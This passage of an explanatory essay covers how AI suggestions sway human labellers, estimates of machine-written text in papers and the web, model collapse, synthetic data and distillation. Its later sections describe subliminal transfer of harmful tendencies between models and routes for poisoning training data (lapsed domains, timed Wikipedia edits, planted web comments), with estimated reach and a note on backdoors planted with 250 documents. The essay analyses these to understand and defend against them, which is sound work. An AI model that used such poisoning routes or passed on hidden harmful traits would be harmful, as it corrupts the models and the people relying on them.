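*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccine decisions in New York, and chose themes for each excerpt from a fixed list. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

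One group worked without help. A second saw a line of text with GPT-4's suggested themes, and a third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. A fourth group got a form with the suggested themes already highlighted. Everyone was free to ignore the suggestions.

Without help, the majority chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. With suggestions on the screen, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Workers adopted most of the suggestions even when told that a machine had made them. The workers didn't save any time, though this may be partly because they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. They felt more confident about the task.

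The model then scored much better against the new labels. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which in its basic form combines precision P (how many of the model's labels people also chose) and recall R (how many of the people's labels the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions were the same in both cases, so the score rose only because the labels had moved towards them. If independent reviewers agree with a model on 60 of 100 cases, and reviewers who see its answers switch to them on half of the other 40, measured agreement rises to 80% without any improvement in the model.

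Agreement between people and Llama, a model from Meta, rose by nearly the same amount when people could see Llama's suggestions, from 0.44 to 0.79. Llama's agreement with GPT-4 was 0.62, higher than either model's agreement with people working alone. Using one model to check another's labels may therefore confirm a habit they share.

Suggestions can also change what a dataset seems to show. Workers without help found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 New York excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. A researcher using the second group's results would conclude that data mattered far more to New Yorkers deciding about the vaccine.

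The experiment could not show which labels were better, because reasonable people disagree about the themes of a conversation. Even the workers without help agreed only moderately with one another. GPT-4 might have identified themes that tired people missed. A rheumatologist who sees "methotrexate daily" on her screen also has the knowledge to question it, while an online worker sorting vaccine conversations mostly lacks such knowledge. The researchers suggest repeating the test with experts.

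High agreement between experts doesn't show that they worked without machine help. When five people were shown pre-highlighted themes, all five agreed far more often than unaided workers did. A buyer who sees a high kappa (a measure of agreement) between two physicians would therefore also need to know whether they were shown suggested answers.

Some researchers openly use language models instead of people to label text. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on this practice in social science. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under certain conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address how to validate the model's labels. If someone later copies the labels into another dataset without noting their source, the next user may mistake them for human judgements.

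### Counting words in scientific abstracts

Published text presents a different difficulty, because anyone can read it but nobody recorded how the authors wrote it. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for changes in vocabulary across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024, rather than judging individual papers.

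For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in each year. They used the shares from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, to project the share for 2024, and then compared that projection with the actual share. "Delves" appeared about 28 times as often as projected.

The idea comes from studies of excess deaths, which compare the number of people who died in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The pandemic also changed the vocabulary of abstracts, but the words that became more common then were mostly about the pandemic itself, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". The words that became more common in 2024 were nearly all stylistic, including "underscores", "showcasing" and "crucial", and no medical discovery explains why authors in unrelated fields suddenly prefer them.

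The size of the excess sets a minimum for how many abstracts a model had touched. Let λ be the share of abstracts that went through a language model, q the share of abstracts that would contain a word without any such help, and h the share that contain it after a model has processed them. The observed share p is then a mixture of the two groups:

p = (1 − λ)q + λh, and therefore p − q = λ(h − q)

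Since h − q cannot be more than 1, λ must be at least the excess p − q. Suppose a word would appear in 5% of abstracts without models, but it appears in 9%. If models put the word into every abstract they process, they processed about 4% of all abstracts. If they put it into only a quarter of those they process, they processed 0.04/(0.25 − 0.05), or 20%. We can't tell from the abstracts alone which is right, so the method gives only a minimum.

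Searching for a single suspicious word misses most machine-processed abstracts, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a group of such words. They then subtracted the number that would have contained one without machine processing. This raised the minimum estimate to 13.5% of all biomedical abstracts in 2024. The minimum reached 40% in some combinations of field, country and journal.

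The minimum holds only if nothing else changed the way people write. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people have become more likely to use words typical of language models, and an author who picked up "delve" from reading chatbot output would add to the excess without using a chatbot. Some chatbot use also goes undetected, because "delve" became notorious in 2024 and authors who use chatbots can delete it. Lists of suspicious words have to be updated as people's writing and models' output change.

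Another method, from Weixin Liang and colleagues, estimates the share of sentences instead of abstracts. They took word frequencies from papers written before ChatGPT and from model-generated text, then calculated which mixture of the two best fitted recent papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025) applies this method to 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. The estimated share reached about 22% in computer science, but no more than 9% in mathematics and in the Nature family of journals. The data in both studies end in 2024, and the share has probably grown since.

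### Peer reviews, Wikipedia and new web pages

Peer reviews are the published text most like the work that AI developers buy. A specialist reads something difficult, judges it and explains why, often close to a deadline. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells an AI-text detector, examined about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a large AI conference. It classed 21% of the reviews as entirely machine-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

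The first figure is a share of text across all reviews, whereas the second is a share of whole reviews and depends on a commercial detector's judgement of each one. AI researchers probably also use chatbots more than most physicians do. But these reviewers were qualified, had agreed to give their own opinion, and were known by name to the organisers. If a fifth of them really did have a model do their reviews, credentials alone are a weak safeguard for paid grading too.

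Pangram also classified only about 1% of the papers submitted to the same conference as fully machine-generated. Researchers apparently take more care with work that appears publicly under their names than with anonymous reviews.

Creston Brooks and colleagues (2024) ran two detectors on Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, and at that setting it flagged about 5% of the new English articles. The difference of about four percentage points is a fairer estimate of machine writing than the raw 5%. This estimate covers only new articles, which are a tiny part of the encyclopedia, and many of the flagged ones were promotional or poorly sourced pages of the kind Wikipedia's editors often delete.

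Estimates for the open web are far higher, and they vary with the definition. In 2025, Graphite, a marketing firm, ran 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl through a commercial detector. It counted an article as machine-generated if the detector attributed most of its text to AI. By that measure, machines have written about half of new articles since late 2024, and the share has stayed fairly level. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examined 900,000 pages it first found in April 2025. Its detector found some AI text on 74% of them but classed only 2.5% as purely machine-written.

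In the same study, 74% of new web pages contain some AI-written text, but only 2.5% are entirely AI-written. Most of the pages are mixtures, and a detector cannot show whether a clinic's staff wrote the dose and a model wrote the introduction, or the other way round.

Graphite's sample matters more for training because builders of open corpora start from the same archive. But the machine-written half of new articles makes up much less than half of the corpus, which also contains pages from many years before ChatGPT. Graphite also did not check which articles a curation pipeline would keep. Duplicate removal and quality filters might discard many of the machine-written ones, or keep them because they are fluent and tidy.

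### Editing and invention

The excess-word method does not separate language editing from fabrication. A researcher might ask a chatbot to correct the English in an accurate case report, or to invent the patient, the dose and the outcome, and either abstract could contain "crucial" and "underscores". Kobak and colleagues found high rates in some countries where few researchers are native speakers of English. This fits with a good deal of language editing, though native speakers may also be better at removing the telltale words.

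Invented content is easier to confirm when readers can look it up, as they can with references. In January 2026 GPTZero, another seller of detection software, reported about 100 false references in roughly 50 of some 4,800 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, or about 1% of them. Some named works that don't exist, and others attached wrong authors or titles to real ones. The figure is weak evidence of how many papers contain invented results, which readers can't look up, and a paper with one false reference may be otherwise sound.

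Editing can also change a claim unintentionally. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries of scientific papers by language models with summaries by people, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' versions. Typically, "the drug reduced pain in these patients" becomes "the drug reduces pain". Summarising changes a text more than correcting grammar does, so the risk is smaller for the rheumatologist in Seoul. The risk is considerable for a clinic that asks a chatbot to condense her report into a page for patients, because the page might keep the weekly dose but leave out that all her patients had healthy kidneys.

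## What happens to a model that learns from machine-written text?

If a crawler saves the clinic's condensed page, a new model may train on a chatbot's version of the rheumatologist's report. People will use that model to write more pages, and a later model may learn from those. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety that can build up when successive generations of models train on model output. Researchers disagree about how serious it is, partly because they define it in different ways.

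### One bell curve, copied many times

The mechanism appears even in a model of a single number. Suppose the weekly methotrexate doses in a hospital follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15 mg and a standard deviation of 4 mg. We take a sample of n doses and fit a normal distribution to it, which means estimating its mean and its variance (the square of the standard deviation). Then we draw n new doses from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit again, and repeat.

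A common choice is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that would make the sample most probable. For the variance, it is the average squared distance from the sample mean x̄:

estimated variance = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This comes out slightly too small on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the sampled doses than the true mean does. The expected estimate is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. The next round starts from the narrower curve and narrows it by the same factor, so after t rounds

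expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. By then, the standard deviation has fallen from 4 mg to about 2.4 mg. If the mean is still 15 mg, the share of patients on less than 7.5 mg drops from about 3% to 0.1%. Most of the curve looks much the same, but unusual doses have almost disappeared.

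Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at its original value. Yet *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still goes to zero with probability 1. Something similar happens to a number that either grows or shrinks by half in each round, with equal chances. Its average across runs never changes, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it, so most runs shrink while a few grow large enough to keep the average constant. For the bell curve with n = 100, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original, although the mean is still 100%.

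The estimated mean also drifts, and with the unbiased estimate it can drift without limit. After 100 rounds of 100 doses, the expected squared drift equals the original variance, which corresponds to a shift of 4 mg.

According to Suresh and colleagues, the number of generations before the variance becomes negligible grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. A bell curve fitted to trillions of data points would hardly change over as many generations as people are likely to train.

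### Why rare knowledge goes first

Even with a corpus of that size, a particular fact can disappear when a model writes the next one, if few documents mention it. Suppose three case reports describe a dangerous interaction between methotrexate and some obscure drug. If a model reproduces exactly the frequencies it saw and writes a new corpus of the same size, it will mention the interaction three times on average, but about 5% (e⁻³) of such corpora will, by chance, not mention it at all. The next model cannot learn about the interaction from a corpus that omits it, and neither can any model after that, unless someone adds real text.

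Suresh and colleagues give a formula for how long a word or symbol survives in this process. Applied to facts, it gives these chances:

| Mentions in the original corpus | Chance of surviving one round | Chance of surviving ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% |
| 3 | 95% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

In the table, how long a fact survives depends on how often it is mentioned, not on the size of the corpus. A fact with a hundred mentions is safe for many generations, while a fact with one mention is probably gone within two or three. What any pharmacist knows by heart is repeated on a hundred web pages, but much expert knowledge is rarely mentioned, such as the course of a rare disease or the holding of a minor court.

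Real language models do more than copy frequencies. They may still express a rare fact by combining related ones, which would slow the loss of rare facts. But common methods of generating text speed up the loss. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that these methods favour probable continuations, so even a perfect model's output would contain too little unusual material.

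Counting how often a subject appears can also miss a loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained small image generators on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing, after deliberately disturbing some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. By analogy, a corpus might mention a rare disease as often as before, while fewer pages describe the symptoms a doctor would recognise it by.

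### Replacing the data or adding to it

The best-known statement of the problem is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a Nature paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and usually varies much less. Their main theorem concerns the bell curve above. If each generation learns only from the previous generation's output, the sample size stays fixed, and the estimates are unbiased, then the variance goes to zero and the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit.

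Whether the drift grows without limit depends on the choice of estimate. With maximum likelihood, the curve still collapses, but it narrows quickly enough that the expected squared drift of its mean never exceeds the original variance.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write a continuation of each passage, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse when the researchers kept no original text, and only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church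 towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The comparison is imperfect because the models that saw some original text also trained for twice as long. The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably made the loss of variety worse. The models also had only 125 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that each generation's data replaces the last. Old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. They compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where one might predict a patient's dose from d characteristics such as weight and kidney function. Each generation fits a line to n patients, uses it to produce new doses with random noise of variance σ², and passes these on. If the new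 doses replace the old, an earlier result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues gives the error after t rounds as

σ²d/(n − d − 1) × t

If each model instead trains on the real doses and all the generated ones so far, the error is

σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the first model's error by 100, and accumulation by 1.63. Accumulation adds less error because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise enters the squared error with a weight of 1/i².

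The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the characteristics are independent and normally distributed, that every round adds the same number of examples with the same amount of noise, and that nobody deletes any examples. The web meets these conditions only loosely. If chatbots write more each year, the latest batch makes up a larger share of the total than the formula assumes.

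Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Replacement raised the error on held-out text in every configuration, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. Because accumulation also gives later models more text, the researchers tried replacement with equally large synthetic sets. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. The "real" data was children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the experiment is good evidence about what copying does but weaker evidence about the variety of human expert writing.

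In another test, with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation. The generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. This kind of loss may not show up in an average error for text either. If one page in 10,000 deals with rare drug interactions and the model's penalty on those pages doubles, the average penalty rises by about 0.01%.

### Eight meanings of collapse

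Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some require a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, while others count any rise. Still others concern the loss of variance, the loss of rare data, or the appearance of output that the real data would never contain. Two groups disagreed about an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said it was not collapse because the rise had stopped.

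Whether Shumailov's language experiment shows collapse also depends on the definition. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper shows the error rising, then falling and settling at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this is not collapse under either of the paper's own two definitions. The experiment does show collapse under another definition, because later models produced strange passages that the first model would never have written.

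Schaeffer and his colleagues think a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely if developers keep training on growing collections of real and synthetic text. But they expect models to lose some rare data, and say nobody knows how much or how quickly. They also think synthetic text may change scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its training data grows, though they cannot yet say how. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so the group is not neutral, which makes its concession about rare data more notable.

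They also calculate that, in the simple counting model, total collapse, when only one word is left, takes time proportional to the size of the corpus, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. But in the same model, a fact mentioned only once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that, in image generators, the variance shrinks too slowly to matter in practice but quality and diversity fall quickly. When each of their models trained only on its predecessor's pictures, later models could do little more than copy their training images.

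### Does accumulation only delay the damage?

Dohmatob and colleagues, who criticise the accumulation result, count a model as collapsed if its error is limited but it stays worse than one trained on real data alone. They argue that models trained partly on synthetic data generally do stay worse, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the accumulation result. In the regression example, accumulation stops the error from growing indefinitely but leaves the final model with up to 64% more error than the first.

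"Delay" is a better description when developers cannot keep or use everything. Shabgahi and colleagues simulated a harsher case, in which the latest model rewrites all the older text in every round and only one new batch of human writing is added. The share of human writing fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages, and collapse was not reliably visible before the sixth. They then changed the training objective to ignore tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are often a sign of its own writing. With this change, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they deteriorated.

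Recent theory is mostly encouraging about averages. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, when bell curves are fitted repeatedly, any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse. Even a shrinking share is enough if it does not shrink too fast. However, the estimates improve more slowly as the real share falls, which matters because developers can run only a finite number of rounds.

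Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, consider many models that learn from one another, as they do on the web. To avoid collapse, each model needs a path to a reliable source, directly or through other models. In their framework, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also has a good source. For a developer, this means that buying some genuine case reports does not protect a model that also keeps learning from the output of a model trained only on its own text.

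Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that damage can occur before the final training starts. Researchers analyzing thousands of variables often start by selecting those that seem relevant. If generated labels guide the selection, it can discard variables that matter, and later fitting cannot recover them. Zhang and Chen demonstrated this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. Accumulating data can prevent this loss only if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables above the others, because more data cannot repair a reversed ranking.

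Reviews do not always reflect these distinctions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. Both statements are true of some definitions and experiments, but neither fairly summarizes the dispute.

For established expert knowledge, the accumulation result is more relevant, because developers already have large archives from before chatbots. No such archive exists for new knowledge. Everything published about a drug approved in 2026 will appear on a web where machines write a large share of new pages. If the drug's side effects are rare, machine-written summaries that omit those effects will outnumber the few genuine case reports.

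### Synthetic data that developers make on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately, and this often improves their models. They know which model wrote it, and they can choose the subjects and throw away what they don't want. They have none of these advantages when a contractor submits a chatbot's answers without telling them.

Microsoft's 2024 technical report on phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, describes a pretraining mixture that was 40% synthetic text and 15% web text rewritten by models. Much of the synthetic text came from GPT-4o, yet phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (56% against 51%). On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, phi-4 scored only 3%, against 39% for GPT-4o. The SimpleQA comparison is unfair to phi-4, which is probably much smaller and which Microsoft had trained to decline questions when unsure.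 Still, the results fit the theory that synthetic text can give a model a lot of practice in reasoning but is a poor way to teach it rare facts.

In a larger study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models to compare kinds of synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, models reached the same error five to ten times faster when a third of their training text was web pages rephrased by a model than when all of it was ordinary web text. Training on rephrased text alone did not produce this gain. Training only on textbook-style passages that a model wrote without a source page gave worse results, and mixtures containing such passages showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

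The rephrased pages were still based on text someone had already written. A model rewriting a page about methotrexate can copy the weekly dose from that page, but a model writing a textbook chapter from memory can add only what it has already learned, correct or not. Kang's models also went through only one round of training, so the study cannot show what happens when later models rephrase text that has already been rephrased.

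### What checking adds

Copying a model's output adds no information about the world. Checking the output can add information if the check draws on something the model lacked or did not use. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers about drug doses, 100 of them wrong. A pharmacist compares them with the official labels and passes 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 855 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the checker is instead a second copy of the model that has all the same errors, it may pass 95% of both groups, which would leave the error rate at 10%.

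Software can easily check answers in mathematics and programming by comparing them with a known result or running the code. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek generated solutions to reasoning problems and kept only those it judged correct, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 other examples and fine-tuned smaller models on the collection. According to DeepSeek's 2025 report, one with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% when the company trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's solutions.

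A checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues studied a simplified classification problem in which a checker chose which machine-generated labels to keep for training. The final model did as well as one trained on correct labels if the checker's accuracy was above a certain threshold, and failed if it was below.

In medicine, few answers come with a test that shows whether they are correct, so a developer may use another model to judge whether an answer looks plausible. But a rare true fact can look less plausible than a common misconception. That model would reject the three case reports on the obscure interaction and accept a fluently written error. Zhang and Chen cite a 2026 result that biased selection of examples can speed up collapse. To protect rare knowledge, a check has to compare the answer with a source, which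 takes about as much expert time as developers hoped to save.

### Errors that pass from teacher to student

Some faults can appear after only one generation of training on machine-written text. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", usually to get a smaller and cheaper model with similar abilities. Wu and colleagues mention distillation as proof that a model can learn well from entirely synthetic labels. But training rewards the student for matching the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong.

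The way the teacher generates its answers affects how many errors it passes on. The earlier model gave "daily", the dangerous dose, a probability of 0.6 and "weekly" 0.4. If the developer samples answers according to these probabilities, about 60% of the student's examples will have the dangerous dose. If the teacher always gives its most probable answer, all of them will, although this method would remove the error entirely if "daily" had a probability of 0.4 instead. In both cases, always using the most probable answer leaves no sign in the student's examples that the original pages disagreed.

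A model trained on another model's output does not copy every mistake. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. When they adjusted the training to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. A model that has already learned the right dose of a drug can apparently still give it after training on some wrong labels. A physician's chatbot-written rubric is more dangerous on a subject where the model has not already learned the right answers.

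A model trained on another model's answers can also copy their style without gaining the knowledge behind them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But targeted tests showed little or no improvement in factual knowledge unless the training examples covered the subject. The models had learned to write fluently and confidently, which made their errors harder for a lay reader to notice.

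### Traits hidden in number lists

A pharmacist could find ordinary inherited errors by reading the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer that a reader cannot see. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the permitted format. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal. The copy chose the owl 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a copy that had not been told to love owls had no such effect.

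In a more worrying version, the teacher model had become generally harmful after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of open questions, while the original model gave none. Xie and Hu note that the effect also appears when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

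The transfer largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not give it the preference. This suggests that the lists contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could learn to decode. The shared parameters explain the transfer, as a short calculation shows.

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model, and suppose that the teacher differs from it by a small change Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ_T, where J is the table of derivatives that says how the output responds to each parameter. If the student also starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, with step size η, its parameters change by

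Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

The overlap between the two changes is Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖², which cannot be negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. If the student has a different base model, its derivatives differ and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but it covers only one small step. Real fine-tuning takes many, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect still occurs in practice.

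The experiments tested preferences and harmful tendencies, not medical facts, so it is unknown whether a model's belief that methotrexate should be taken daily could pass to another model through lists of numbers. Xie and Hu point out that it is also unclear whether such traits persist over several rounds of distillation. The requirement that teacher and student share a base model narrows the risk in the trade in expert data. If a physician working for one company secretly pastes in answers from another company's chatbot, the company buying the data mainly has to worry about errors that a careful reader could find. But the contractors in Cox's investigation were working on OpenAI's projects. If any of them used ChatGPT, teacher and student may have shared a base model, and the text could have passed on traits that a reader would miss even after checking every sentence.

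## Can outsiders get false claims into training data?

A misprint, a chatbot's summary or a contractor's shortcut can change a weekly dose to a daily one without anyone intending harm. To teach a model the wrong dose deliberately, someone would have to get it into material that a developer collects. They could edit a reference work such as Wikipedia, buy a lapsed web domain that a dataset still points to, post comments on other people's pages, or build networks of sites for crawlers to find. They could also take a job writing or grading expert data.

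Working as a contractor is the most direct way to get false claims into training data, because the work reaches the developer without passing through a crawler or a curation pipeline, and only reviewers check it. But the saboteur who spoke to 404 Media was spoiling ratings in general, which is easier than planting a particular claim, and nobody has published an estimate of how often contractors do either. Researchers know more about routes through the web.

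### Lapsed domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a model's training set. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied what such data does to a model, but most assumed that an attacker could get it in.

They began with image datasets whose builders, for reasons of copyright and storage, publish only web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, so if a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, whoever buys it controls what later users receive. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few lapsed domains, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have corrupted.

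They also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of three million images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was showing adverts. They found nothing malicious among the domains they sampled from LAION-400M.

This problem is now partly fixed. Six of the datasets publish a hash for each picture (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and the most popular download program can check it. The check also rejects many harmless files, because site owners resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

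Lapsed domains matter less for expert text because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. A domain's new owner can affect later crawls but not the copies already saved.

Carlini and colleagues also studied a route through Wikipedia. Developers usually train on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Using records of past edits, the researchers estimated that well-timed changes could have got into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, and of 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in the other languages they studied, depending on the language. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

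One remedy is to hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make during that time. Volunteers take no more than five minutes to undo about half of the edits they eventually reject, and no more than a day to undo about 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the foundation's procedure.

### Comments on other people's pages

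Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus. Graf and colleagues therefore studied something found all over the web, the comment section. They estimated the chance that a crawled page would carry a planted comment into the finished corpus as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them.

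For the second, they worked on saved copies of web pages so that no real site was affected. They replaced the existing comments with their own short questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, and ran the software that reduces a page to plain text. The inserted text remained in the output 71.9% of the time.

The third probability comes from the filters in the Dolma 3 pipeline. Of the pages that reached this stage, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those still left passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

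The whole estimate is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Out of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 have comments. A planted comment would survive extraction on about 2,440 of those, and about 134 of these pages would reach the corpus. That is 0.13% by the paper's measured figures, though its introduction gives 0.15%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents in the corpus. The filters discard most pages, so the share of the finished corpus that an attacker could reach is probably higher than 0.13%. But the estimate assumes that the attacker posts on every page with a comment section, which nobody could do. A single comment is also a small part of most pages, so the share of poisoned text would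 be much lower than the share of poisoned documents.

Even so, a small share could matter, given that other researchers have planted backdoors in models with as few as 250 documents.

### How one stage changes the result

The probabilities multiply, so a developer or site owner who halves any one of them halves the result. The table shows the result when one stage changes and the others keep the values Graf and colleagues measured.

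| Assumption | Pages open to the comment | Comment survives extraction | Page survives filtering | Pages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 3.4% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 0.13% |
| Only pages that accept comments without an account | 0.8% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| Extraction strips nine in ten of the comments it now keeps | 3.4% | 7.2% | 5.5% | 0.013% |
| Extraction strips every comment | 3.4% | 0% | – | 0% |

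The second row uses another of their samples, in which 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. Many of the other sites let anyone register, so the real figure may lie between the first two rows. It could also be lower than both, because a saved page does not show whether the site has a spam filter or moderator.

An attacker could reach about 0.03% of the corpus through comments. Wikipedia makes up a larger share, but an attacker can't change all of it. If timed edits could get into 6.5% of its articles, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, they would reach about 0.004% of the corpus, roughly a seventh of what comments would reach.

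Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments as one defence. On a clinic's page about methotrexate, where the comments add nothing to the leaflet, this would lose little useful information. But on a forum where pharmacists answer one another's questions, the discussion is the useful part, and a developer who removed it would lose expertise along with the planted claims.

Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments survived the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with ordinary comments, a difference they did not consider significant. One test comment that passed claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. Having GPT-4.1 redraft comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, did not significantly raise the survival rate. Whether a comment survives may depend mostly on the rest of the page.

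Some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training, which removes most gibberish but keeps most fluent false statements. In a separate test, claims that one company or product was better than another survived rephrasing in 65% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in about 1%. If the 65% rate applied generally, rephrasing would lower the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

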